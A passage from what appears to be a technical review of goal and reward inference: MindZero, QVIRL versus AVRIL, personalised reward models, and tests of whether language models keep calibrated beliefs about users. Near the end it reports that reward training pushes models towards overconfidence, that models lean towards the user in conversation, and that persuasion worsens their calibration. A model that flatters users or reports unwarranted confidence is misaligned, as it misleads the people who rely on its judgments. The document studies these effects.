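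The entropy term does not prevent this, because it counts two copies of the same goal as uncertainty between different goals. With duplicates, the reward can exceed the log probability of the behaviour, so it is no longer a lower bound.

GridWorld's output format requires the model to name the nearer object of each pair first, which stops it from listing a pair in both orders but not from repeating it. In Zhang and colleagues' household tasks, the problem is more likely to be near-duplicates, such as setting the table with two glasses or with three. These are different goals, and a proper prior would divide its probability among all such variants. But here a language model judges the plausibility of each goal separately, so the scores need not add up to one. A kind of goal with many plausible variants on the list could get too much probability in total.

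The household prompt does ask for diverse goals. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues write that mode seeking, the tendency of ELBO training to settle on one peak, does not become mode collapse in MindZero. They attribute the diversity of its goals to the design of the prior, the use of several hypotheses and the entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the goal with the largest $w_i$. When the bonus was removed in an experiment, the speed-up from household help fell from 19.1% to 5.2%. This shows that some spread is useful, but a diverse list can still have the wrong probabilities.

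### How well MindZero answers questions and helps people

Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero on questions with two possible answers, such as which object a person is about to pick up, and on helping a simulated person finish a task. The table compares a small language model before and after training, and a larger commercial model, Gemini-3-Flash. The speed-up is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus one.

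| Test | Small model before training | After MindZero training | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld questions, correct | 43.3% | 92.3% | 68.0% |
| Household questions, correct | 42.8% | 72.7% | 67.2% |
| GridWorld help, speed-up | −0.1% | 24.5% | 0.0% |
| Household help, speed-up | 2.3% | 19.1% | 17.7% |

The small model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL in GridWorld and a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 in the household. Before training, both scored below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speed-up in GridWorld because their goal predictions changed constantly, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up.

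The training did not work equally well for every model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had the best MindZero score on the household questions, 77.8%, but sped up the helping tasks by only 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues had first taught it the output format with examples from a larger model, and they suggest that it also learned to reproduce the examples' poor quality. AutoToM uses a language model to carry out explicit Bayesian inference for each question. With Gemini-3-Flash it scored 80.2% on the household questions, slightly higher than any MindZero model, but it was too slow for the helping tasks.

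The household helper combined the network's one-pass belief with sequential Monte Carlo, which carries a weighted set of guesses from step to step and updates it as new evidence arrives. The speed-ups therefore measure the network and this method together.

Twelve students at Johns Hopkins University also did four household tasks in a simulated apartment. Help from the untrained Qwen3 model sped them up by 2.6% on average, compared with 19.7% for MindZero and 23.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. MindZero sped people up in all four tasks, by 7.6% to 37.5%, while the untrained model slowed them down in two. The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The reported standard errors match the variation between the four task averages, so the test apparently compared only four pairs of numbers and could easily have missed a real difference.

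Zhang and colleagues do not report any measure of calibration. They plot the accuracy of the predicted goals, which rose steadily as tasks progressed. Since they set the simulated person's goal in every episode, they could have used the same runs to check how often goals with a reported probability of 80% were right. The speed-ups do not show whether the probabilities were well calibrated, because a helper can save time with poorly calibrated ones if its best guesses are good and wrong guesses do little harm.

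### Which systems tested their uncertainty

Only Jha and colleagues compared beliefs about goals with an exact posterior. The ToMnet's forecasts were compared with exact inference for agents without goals, while its results on goal-seeking agents measure how well it predicted their behaviour. MindZero's results cover only accuracy and speed-up.

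## How close do learned reward posteriors come to the exact one?

Jha and colleagues could compute an exact posterior because their worlds had at most 90 hypotheses. For continuous rewards, the reference is a long run of MCMC sampling instead. Bajgar and colleagues compared two methods with such a reference: QVIRL, their own 2026 method, and AVRIL, a 2021 method by Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar. QVIRL's posterior was close to the sampled one, while AVRIL's was far too narrow.

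### Inferring action values before rewards

Both methods do inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from the behaviour of someone who acts to maximise it. Researchers call this person the expert, even when the person makes mistakes. Like the MCMC method ValueWalk, both methods avoid planning by working from $Q^*$, the total reward the expert can expect after each action, to the reward:

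$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If an action has a $Q^*$ of 5, the best action in $s'$ has a $Q^*$ of 4, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then the reward is $5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 1.4$.

QVIRL therefore learns a belief about $Q^*$ and derives its belief about the reward from it. It approximates the belief about $Q^*$ with a Gaussian. For each state and action, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation, and a few numbers that determine how strongly this value is correlated with others. The correlations matter because the Boltzmann model depends only on differences in $Q^*$. An expert behaves the same whether its two actions are worth 5 and 4 or 105 and 104. One can therefore learn the difference from demonstrations without learning the overall level, and a belief without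 correlations can't represent that.

The maximum in the formula is a problem because the larger of two Gaussian quantities is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL approximates it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, taking the actions one at a time if there are more than two. Suppose the next state offers two actions whose values are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The larger value has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Bajgar and colleagues also tested a cruder version that uses only the action with the highest mean. In this example, it would set the value of the next state to 0 and so overestimate the reward by $0.9\times0.56$, or about 0.5.

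QVIRL's training objective resembles the ELBO, but it takes the logarithm of each action's average probability over the belief, whereas the ELBO averages the log probability. In the walker example, a belief that maximised this kind of objective would give A a probability of 0.76 after two steps towards A, when the exact posterior is 0.80. After five steps it would give 0.93 instead of 0.97. So even perfect training would not produce the exact posterior, although in this example the belief would be underconfident rather than overconfident.

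### A test on 100 small worlds

Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random worlds of 8 by 8 squares, with a random reward on every square. In each world, a simulated expert gave five demonstrations of up to five steps, so the data covered at most 25 of the 64 squares. Both methods used the $\beta$ that generated the demonstrations and the prior that generated the rewards. The reference for each world was their ValueWalk samples.

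| | ValueWalk (reference) | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% region | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% region | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance of the reward belief from the reference | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance of the action forecasts from the reference | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

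QVIRL's coverage is almost exactly right, but a method that learned nothing and returned the prior would also have accurate coverage. If the prior's standard deviation is 3 and the log density is an average per square, the prior would score about −2.52. The reference is only 0.09 nats better, because a few short demonstrations give little information about most squares.

The distances from the reference are more informative. QVIRL's Wasserstein distance for rewards is less than a third of AVRIL's. The distance for actions is the share of probability that a method's forecasts assign differently from the reference, and QVIRL's 0.21 is only slightly better than AVRIL's 0.25. So QVIRL is right on average over squares but still differs noticeably from the exact posterior in particular cases.

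The reference itself covers slightly less than 90%, by about three standard errors. One possible reason is that the program also made episodes end at the highest-reward squares. An observer who knows where episodes end could infer something about the rewards, but the prior does not account for this.

### Why AVRIL's beliefs are too narrow

AVRIL trains one network to output a mean and variance for the reward in each state, and another to output a single estimate of $Q^*$. A soft constraint pushes the reward belief to give high probability to the reward that this estimate implies. Because many $Q^*$ functions fit the demonstrations and each implies different rewards, a belief fitted to only one of them will be too narrow.

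A simplified calculation shows how strongly the constraint can affect the width. Suppose the objective adds $\lambda$ times the log density that the reward belief gives to the implied reward, and subtracts the divergence from a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. If the implied reward equals the mean of the belief, the only terms that involve the belief's standard deviation $\sigma$ are

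$$(1-\lambda)\ln\sigma-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

The objective is largest at $\sigma^2=(1-\lambda)\sigma_0^2$. When $\lambda$ is 1 or more, there is no best width, because the objective keeps improving as the belief shrinks to a point. The demonstrations do not appear in this result, so the width would depend on the engineer's choice of $\lambda$ instead of on the evidence.

Bajgar and colleagues saw much the same in a 3-by-3 grid world. With $\lambda=0.1$, the posterior was almost the prior. With $\lambda=0.2$, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine squares, when it should have been between 40 and 64. With $\lambda=0.5$, it fell below 0.001 in eight squares. In the simplified calculation, the collapse begins at $\lambda=1$, but the actual constraint is a sum over actions. If it scores the same reward belief for all five actions in a square, its weight is five times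 as large, and the collapse would begin at $\lambda=0.2$.

The comparison in the 100 worlds favored AVRIL in one respect, because Bajgar and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that brought it closest to the reference on ten separate worlds. This tuning is impossible in a problem with no reference.

### Using the posteriors to ask and to avoid risk

Bajgar and colleagues also let each method choose where the expert should start the next demonstration, based on the expected information gain about the reward, with up to 30 requests per world. QVIRL did nearly as well as the reference, but AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that AVRIL's uncertainty did not change enough as the demonstrations came in. A belief whose width mostly reflects $\lambda$ would behave this way, because its width can't be used to tell which squares the demonstrations have already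 given information about.

Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game, had no reference posterior. QVIRL chose among 100 starting points in the game and did substantially better than random choice, averaged over ten runs.

A posterior can also help an assistant avoid bad outcomes. In a small example, a square with an unknown reward lies on the shortest route to the goal. Under QVIRL's belief after one demonstration, the shortcut has an expected total reward of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for the long way round. If the planner instead values the unknown square at its mean reward minus two standard deviations, the shortcut is worth 2.7, and the assistant takes the long way round. With a collapsed belief, the standard deviation would be close to zero, so subtracting it would have almost no effect.

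To test this on the 100 worlds, Bajgar and colleagues computed two policies from each posterior. One maximises the average return, and the other, the risk-averse policy, maximises the average return in the worst 10% of cases. They evaluated the policies under the reference posterior and under the true reward. On their scale, 0 is the return of random actions under the true reward and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. Returns under the posterior can exceed 100 because some rewards that are plausible under it allow higher returns than the true one.

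| Policy | True reward | Average under the reference | Worst 10% under the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, risk-averse | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

Bajgar and colleagues conclude that the risk-averse policies did better in the worst cases for every method. For QVIRL the gain was 0.7 points, with standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8, which is not a clear improvement. Its risk-averse policy also lost about 17 points of average return. The reference gained 2.2 points in the worst cases, also within its errors, but lost much less average return. All the policies ran on the same worlds, so comparing them world by world might have detected smaller differences.

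So QVIRL's posterior had the right coverage but was a poor guide to the worst cases. The coverage test checks each square separately, while a policy's return depends on the rewards of all the squares on its path. If the posterior is wrong about which rewards tend to be low together, the estimate of the worst total can be wrong even when every square passes the test. Bajgar and colleagues also suggest that QVIRL describes the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its mean.

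AVRIL's average policy did worse than random actions, and its risk-averse policy improved on it greatly. Even so, both did much worse than QVIRL's.

### Networks that amortize over states

We can learn little about the amortization gap from these errors. QVIRL and AVRIL amortize over states, so they never have to produce a belief about an unfamiliar person in one pass. For small worlds like these, where rewards depend only on the state, Bajgar and colleagues also describe a version of QVIRL that stores the means and covariances without a network. AVRIL's overconfidence comes mainly from its objective and would remain even if each state's belief were fitted separately.

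The test also assumes that the observer knows how reliable the expert is. In another experiment, Bajgar and colleagues trained QVIRL with the wrong $\beta$, using four values that ranged from a random expert to a nearly optimal one. Slightly underestimating the expert's reliability worked better than slightly overestimating it. With only one demonstration, deliberately setting $\beta$ too low gave the best results. But they measured the probability the method gave to the best action, so we don't know how the errors affected coverage.

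In larger worlds, QVIRL's objective weights the divergence from the prior by a factor the engineer has to choose, so the result is a tempered belief, not an estimate of the exact posterior. Two video games give some indirect evidence about its forecasts. On Pong, QVIRL's average log score for the expert's next action was −2.09, compared with −12.43 for IQ-Learn, a method that learns a single estimate of $Q^*$. The two played about equally well (19.7 and 20.0 points). QVIRL's forecasts are less extreme because they average over its uncertainty about $Q^*$, which avoids heavy penalties when the expert does something unexpected. Better action forecasts are useful, but they do not establish that QVIRL's beliefs about rewards are right.

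### Beliefs about users from a few comparisons

Methods that personalise language models amortize inference over people. Developers often train a reward model, a network that scores a model's responses, on people's choices between two responses. They usually model these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options. It gives the probability of choosing response $A$ over $B$ as $e^{r(A)}/(e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)})$, where $r$ is the score. Using one score for everyone averages the preferences of people who disagree.

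Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, added a hidden variable $z$, a list of numbers that describes the user. An encoder takes in a few of the user's earlier comparisons and outputs a Gaussian belief $q(z)$, and the score of a response depends on $z$. The two networks learn together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\ln p(y\mid A,B,z)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

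where $y$ is the user's choice between $A$ and $B$. With $\lambda=1$ this has the form of an ELBO. For a new user, the encoder needs one pass.

When users had conflicting preferences, the method predicted their choices better than a model that gives each response a single score for all users. Poddar and colleagues took a public data set that rates responses on several qualities and simulated two users, one who always prefers the more helpful response and one who always prefers the more honest one. They kept only the pairs on which the two disagree. With GPT-2, a small language model, the personalised model predicted 74.8% of the choices and the single-score model predicted 49.8%. With four simulated users, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

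### What the encoder's variance means

In these experiments $\lambda$ was zero, which removed the divergence term, so nothing in the objective penalised overly narrow beliefs. The average log probability over draws from $q$ can't exceed the log probability at the best single $z$, so the optimal belief puts all its probability on that $z$.

The encoder can still represent uncertainty through the location of $z$. Suppose half of users prefer detailed answers and half prefer short ones, and each user chooses the preferred kind two-thirds of the time. If a user has chosen the detailed answer in five of eight comparisons, the exact posterior probability that the user prefers detail is 0.80, and the probability that the next choice is the detailed answer is 0.60. The encoder can map all such users to one value of $z$, and the reward model can learn to forecast 0.60 for that value. The forecast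 would be correct, but the variance of $z$ would wrongly indicate that the user's type is certain.

On another data set, about pets, $\lambda$ was 0.0001, which weights the evidence as if it had occurred 10,000 times. In the simulated robot tasks, $\lambda$ varied between 0 and 1 during training, so the optimum changed as the networks learned.

Poddar and colleagues report that the posterior variance behaves sensibly in one respect. In a task where a robot tidies a kitchen, some users sort objects by material and others by function. Questions on which both kinds of user agree do not reveal which kind a user is, and they attribute the wide posteriors to such questions. Accuracy rose with the number of questions, as it should, but they do not report whether the posteriors had the correct width.

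They also tested robustness by flipping some of a user's earlier answers. The method still beat the plain model when 25% of the answers were wrong, and longer histories helped. When half are flipped, the answers contain no information about the user, and the method's accuracy fell to that of the plain model. This drop doesn't show that the encoder was uncertain, because on pairs where two users always disagree, an encoder that confidently picks a user at random is right half the time, as often as one that reports no preference.

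A further experiment used the variance to choose questions. The program sampled sets of comparisons and selected the set whose answers would narrow the belief about $z$ the most, on average. In the simulated robot tasks, it needed half as many questions as random selection to reach the same performance, or about a quarter as many according to an appendix. It saved questions even though it treated all combinations of answers as equally likely, including ones that no user would give.

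This is evidence that the variances are useful for ranking sets of answers, but not that they are calibrated. The program measures narrowing by the logarithm of the standard deviations. If every standard deviation after the answers were ten times too small, every set of questions would score higher by the same amount, and the program would choose the same set.

### Predictions without the variance

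Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) reimplemented the method as a baseline for predicting the choices of real chatbot users in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They sampled $z$ during training but set its variance to zero at evaluation, for consistency. With two sizes of Llama model, the method predicted 58.3% and 58.2% of choices on PRISM, a data set of chatbot ratings from people around the world. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, it predicted 56.7% and 54.9%, with margins of error of almost 6 points.

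Dropping the variance makes forecasts more extreme. Suppose the first of two responses scores $z$ higher than the second, and the belief about $z$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The probability of choosing the first response is 0.73 at the mean, but about 0.65 averaged over the belief. Both forecasts favour the first response, so they have the same accuracy, and the accuracy that Ryan and colleagues report doesn't measure the benefit of keeping the variance. An assistant that decides whether to ask by how close the forecast is to 0.5 would ask less often if the variance were dropped.

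### Multiplying the evidence from each comparison

The method of Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, turns each comparison into its own Gaussian and multiplies them together. If comparison $i$ gives mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the belief about the user has

$$\sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i \sigma_i^{-2}},\qquad \mu_u=\sigma_u^2\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

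Unlike simple averaging, this takes the number of comparisons into account. But the means $\mu_i$ do not appear in the formula for the variance, so the belief narrows at the same rate whether or not the comparisons agree. If two comparisons each have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, their product has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.71. If one of the means is −3 instead, the product has mean 0 and the same standard deviation. After ten comparisons split evenly between 3 and −3, the standard deviation is 0.32, and the belief is concentrated near 0, even though each comparison on its own makes 0 unlikely.

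The formula is right if the user has one fixed preference and the contradictions are random errors of known size, but not if the user wants short answers about cooking and long ones about history. The network cannot correct for this by widening the Gaussians when comparisons conflict, because it processes each comparison separately.

Lee and colleagues illustrate their uncertainty with four PRISM users. One with three comparisons has a $\sigma_u$ of 0.75. Of two users with ten comparisons each, the one with varied preferences has a $\sigma_u$ of 0.56, higher than the one with more consistent preferences. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to the diversity of preferences, but under the formula it can only come from the widths of the individual Gaussians. Since $\sigma_u$ falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, a typical comparison must have a width of about $0.56\times\sqrt{10}=1.8$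 for the user with varied preferences and $0.75\times\sqrt3=1.3$ for the user with three comparisons. The network evidently treated each comparison from the user with varied preferences as less informative, but this doesn't mean that it detected the inconsistency between them.

### From the belief to a forecast

Lee and colleagues then compare the user's Gaussian with a fixed number of Gaussians shared by all users, eight in most experiments, each with its own way of scoring responses. Scores from the shared Gaussians closest to the user's get the most weight. The distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the shared Gaussians all had the same standard deviation, the second term would be the same for each and wouldn't affect the weights. An uncertain user would then get exactly the same weights as a certain user with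 the same mean, whereas a Bayesian would spread the weights more evenly as the uncertainty grew.

The variance in the forecast measures how much the shared scores disagree, not the encoder's uncertainty about the user. Suppose the user has equal weight on two scores, and one rates the first response 3 points higher while the other rates it 1 point lower. The average difference is 1 and the variance is 4, so the method forecasts a probability of 0.65 for the first response, where the plain formula would give 0.73. If the user's preferences follow only one of the two scores and we don't know which, the correct forecast is 0.61, the average of the 0.95 and 0.27 that the two scores give separately. If the user cares equally about what both scores measure, the difference is 1 and 0.73 is correct. The method uses the same weights in both cases, although only the first involves uncertainty about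 the user's goal.

Training does not require $\sigma_u$ to be the width of a posterior either. With an ELBO, the program scores samples of $z$ drawn from the belief, so a belief that is too wide lowers the score. Here the program instead puts $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ directly into the distance formula and draws samples only for the penalty that keeps users close to a prior. Lee and colleagues chose that penalty's weight, 0.001, by accuracy.

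### What the tests of variational reward factorization measured

Lee and colleagues measure calibration by the expected calibration error of the predicted choices. They compare their method with a plain Bradley–Terry model on simulated users (PersonalLLM), PRISM, and TL;DR, in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts.

| Data | Plain model | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 0.016 | 0.010 |
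| PRISM | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| TL;DR, 100 training comparisons per user | 0.135 | 0.076 |
| TL;DR, 150 training comparisons per user | 0.116 | 0.122 |

The error fell sharply on PRISM and in the smaller TL;DR setting, but not in the larger TL;DR one. The plain model neither personalises nor uses variance, so the comparison can't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of variance. Better predictions for each user could reduce the error even if $\sigma_u$ were meaningless.

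Ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component at a time, could separate them. Replacing the loss that includes the disagreement between the shared scores lowered accuracy on the simulated users from 95.3% to 92.6%. Replacing the product of Gaussians with a simple average lowered it only to 94.9%. On each of the other two data sets, the same change lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, but the full model's results varied between runs by 0.3 points on one and 1.1 on the other. None of the ablations removed $\sigma_u$ while keeping the rest, and all of them measured accuracy, not calibration. The results support the new loss but do not show whether the encoder's uncertainty about the user contributes anything.

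Lee and colleagues also split unseen PRISM users into three groups by reported uncertainty, $\sigma_u$, and their method was the most accurate in each. But to test the uncertainty estimates, we would need to know whether predictions were less reliable for users with a higher $\sigma_u$.

### Exact posteriors for simulated users

Poddar et al., Ryan et al., and Lee et al. never compared an encoder's belief with an exact posterior. Their simulated users were simple enough to make this comparison possible, but for real users they would first have needed a trustworthy human model.

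With only the helpful user and the honest user, one comparison is enough for the exact posterior to identify the user with certainty, because each user follows a fixed rule and the two disagree on every pair. The encoder's 74.8% accuracy therefore reflects difficulty in judging which response is more helpful or honest, not a lack of evidence about the user. Since the correct belief is always certainty, this benchmark can't test whether an encoder is unsure when it should be. The version with four users could, because some comparisons rule out only one or two of them.

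PersonalLLM allows a better test. Lee and colleagues gave each simulated user random weights on ten scores. In their most varied setting, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one score, so there are in effect ten kinds of user. A program could list the ten, discard those that would have chosen differently from the user, and average the forecasts of the rest to get the exact forecast. The plain model predicts 90.4% of the choices in this setting, which suggests that different kinds of user mostly agree. A few comparisons would therefore often leave several kinds possible, and the exact forecast would show how uncertain an encoder's forecast should be.

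Variational preference learning may not work as well outside its original experiments. When Lee and colleagues ran it on these same users, it predicted 86.6% of the choices correctly, fewer than the plain model did. They cite later work that attributes such failures to posterior collapse when each user provides little feedback. But collapse alone should only reduce the method's accuracy to that of the plain model, since the reward model could ignore $z$, so something else probably went wrong in training as well.

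## Do language models keep calibrated beliefs about what a user wants?

The personalised reward models of Poddar and Lee output a mean and a variance for each user. A chatbot doesn't, so researchers have to infer its belief about the user from its answers, its probabilities or its internal activations. In experiments published in 2026, language models usually changed their predictions in the right direction as they received new evidence, but often by the wrong amount.

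### Adapting to a conversation as amortized inference

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text, and this training maximises the log score. The text has hidden causes, such as what the writer wanted. The best possible predictor would have to weigh these causes as Bayes' rule does, like the networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on coins. After training, the weights stay fixed and the model adapts to a new user only by reading what they write. This is amortized inference, with the conversation as the observed behaviour.

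The argument covers only the best predictor on the training text. The people who wrote that text want different things from the people who ask an assistant to book a flight, so the prior can be wrong. The model also has no reason to distinguish between two goals that lead to the same words.

Developers then train the model further on rewards, which changes the objective. Suppose the user wants flight A with probability 0.8, and a correct recommendation earns a reward of 1. A model that recommends A with probability $q$ earns on average

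$$0.8q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+0.6q$$

This is largest at $q=1$. Reward training therefore pushes the model towards certainty in its output, even if its evidence supports only 80% confidence. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier results that fit this. OpenAI reported that further training made GPT-4 much less calibrated, and Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour confident answers regardless of their quality.

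### Three readings of a model's belief

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a number, reading the probabilities it gives to the tokens of each possible answer, or observing its choices. Assistants that decide when to ask a question depend on these measurements. For example, the flight assistants in *Value of Information* (2026) take confidence from token probabilities in one method and also use prompts that ask a model to estimate a posterior over the user's preferences.

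An assistant's choices reveal the least about its uncertainty. Suppose a user's liking for cheap flights is a weight between 0 and 1. One assistant is certain that the weight is 0.5, and another gives equal probability to 0 and 1. If the value of a flight is a weighted sum of its features, both assistants calculate the same expected values and recommend the same flight, even though only the second would learn anything by asking the user about the weight.

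Token probabilities contain more information, but they depend on both the model's belief and how it chooses an answer. If a coin has landed heads in 75 of 100 flips and the prompt asks for a prediction of the next flip, the best single guess is always heads. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.99 may therefore have a poor estimate of the coin's bias, or it may be giving its best guess. The order of the answer options also affects the probabilities, so Samanta and colleagues repeated each question with the options rotated through every position and averaged the results.

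### Learning from a Bayesian assistant

Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which a program can calculate the exact posterior over the user's preferences. In each of five rounds, a simulated user picks one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a fixed weight for each feature, chosen from five values between −1 and 1, so there are at most 625 possible users. A program called the Bayesian assistant updates its belief after every choice and recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

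Qiu and colleagues then trained one copy of a language model to imitate the assistant's recommendations, a method they call Bayesian teaching, and another copy to predict the user's actual choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original study, examined the same models more closely. For Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), agreement with the assistant's recommendations was 84% for the copy trained on them, 69% for the copy trained on the user's choices, and close to the 33% expected from guessing for the original model. The same ordering held for versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

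One likely reason that imitating an assistant that is sometimes wrong works better than learning from the user's true choices is that the true choices are noisier labels. Suppose the evidence so far gives three flights probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the user's favourite, and the assistant recommends the first. The first flight is the user's true choice only half the time, so a model trained on true choices needs many similar cases to learn that it is the best recommendation, whereas a model trained on the assistant's recommendations gets the same answer every time.

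This also means that Bayesian teaching does not train calibrated token probabilities. The model trained on true choices gets its best log score by assigning the options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the model trained on recommendations gets its best by assigning 1, 0 and 0, which hides the assistant's uncertainty. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models' token probabilities were more concentrated than the assistant's. They sharpened the assistant's choice probabilities before comparing, so the remaining divergences (0.10 for the taught model and 0.26 for the other, when each agreed with the assistant) don't show whether the models' confidence is at the right level.

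The taught model did follow changes in uncertainty better than the model trained on true choices. The spread of its probabilities had a correlation of 0.61 with the spread of the assistant's, compared with 0.30 for the other model. When the taught model disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained probes, which are linear functions, to predict the assistant's belief about each preference from a model's activations. They then used the predicted beliefs in the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the assistant by only 2 percentage points, to 86%, for the taught model and by 9 points, to 78%, for the other model. The other model's activations therefore contained information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect.

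To test whether the taught model's recommendations depended on this information, the researchers shifted its activations towards those typical of a different preference. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new preference required it and stayed the same otherwise. This happened 77% of the time in the taught model and 52% of the time in the other model, compared with 50% expected by chance. Random shifts of the same size had almost no effect.

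Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap arises because the model has to serve all users with one pass, while the assistant does exact inference for each. In work on variational autoencoders, this is called an amortization gap. But apart from some test sets with random choices, the evidence comes from users who follow the assistant's human model, so it does not show that the taught model would be well calibrated about real travellers.

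### Updating over many turns

BayesBench tests models that have had no such teaching. Samanta and colleagues evaluated seven versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, one per message, and the researchers read the probability it gives to heads on the next flip. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the exact probability after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is 0.745 for 75 heads in 100 flips.

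The models usually moved their estimates in the right direction. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. The prompt gave the running totals of heads and tails, so poor counting is unlikely to be the main cause of these errors.

Forecast accuracy also depended on how the flips were divided among messages. For the smallest Qwen model, the average error was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten per message, and 18.2 with all 100 in one message. The exact posterior depends only on the totals, so these differences are entirely due to inference error.

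The second task is closer to goal inference. Samanta and colleagues used a public collection of film ratings to build four types of user with different tastes. The prompt described each type by its average rating for every film, with the titles hidden. The model then saw one user's ratings of 50 films and gave probabilities for the user's type and for the user's rating of another film. The table shows the share of probability that each model placed differently from the exact answer.

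| Model | User's type | Rating of a new film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| Llama 8B | 61.9% | 39.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama 70B | 45.4% | 53.0% |

The larger models were better at inferring the type, but their rating forecasts were further from the exact ones. Some gap is expected because the exact calculation used each type's full distribution of ratings, while the models were given only averages. This difference doesn't explain why the forecasts got worse as the models got larger.

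Overconcentration could make a model's forecast diverge from the exact one even when their averages match. Suppose the exact forecast gives one to five stars probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model gives three stars a probability of 1. Both forecasts average three stars, but the model has shifted 60% of the probability onto three stars from the other ratings. This would fit another finding by Samanta and colleagues, that the error in the models' average predicted rating generally fell or levelled off as ratings accumulated.

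Before asking for the rating, the researchers also told each model which type it had judged most likely. This modestly reduced the error for some models. So part of the problem is that a model can infer something about a user and fail to use it, as the flight model trained on true choices did.

### When the model takes part in the conversation

Unlike an observer of the walker, a chatbot affects its own evidence, because its replies become part of the text it reads next and can change what the user says.

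Samanta and colleagues measured this with 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. In one condition, the tested model received the facts in order. In the other, a second language model played the poster and revealed the same facts in conversation, while the tested model replied as an adviser. In conversation, the tested models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault.

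This bias towards the user was strongest early, when the facts were still ambiguous, and the larger models reduced it as evidence arrived. By the end, the conversation had raised the error for posters who were at fault and lowered it for those who weren't. The average error over both groups was clearly higher only for the Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Such stories have no exact posterior, so the experiment shows that the conversation shifted the probabilities but not what the correct probabilities were.

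A medical task gave a similar result to the film ratings. The models judged how urgent a simulated patient's condition was, but the patient might exaggerate or play down the symptoms. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true style of reporting, but their error in judging urgency stayed about the same. Even when patients reported accurately, the models misjudged between 54% and 95% of the urgent cases, often calling them emergencies.

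Users can also mislead a model directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three models factual questions and then sent a message to persuade them to change their answers. They measured the models' expected calibration error before and after this message. The table gives the results for the TriviaQA dataset in percentage points. The likelihood is the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

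| Model | Likelihood, before | Likelihood, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 26.4 | 22.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.1 | 33.4 | 43.6 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.2 | 15.5 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

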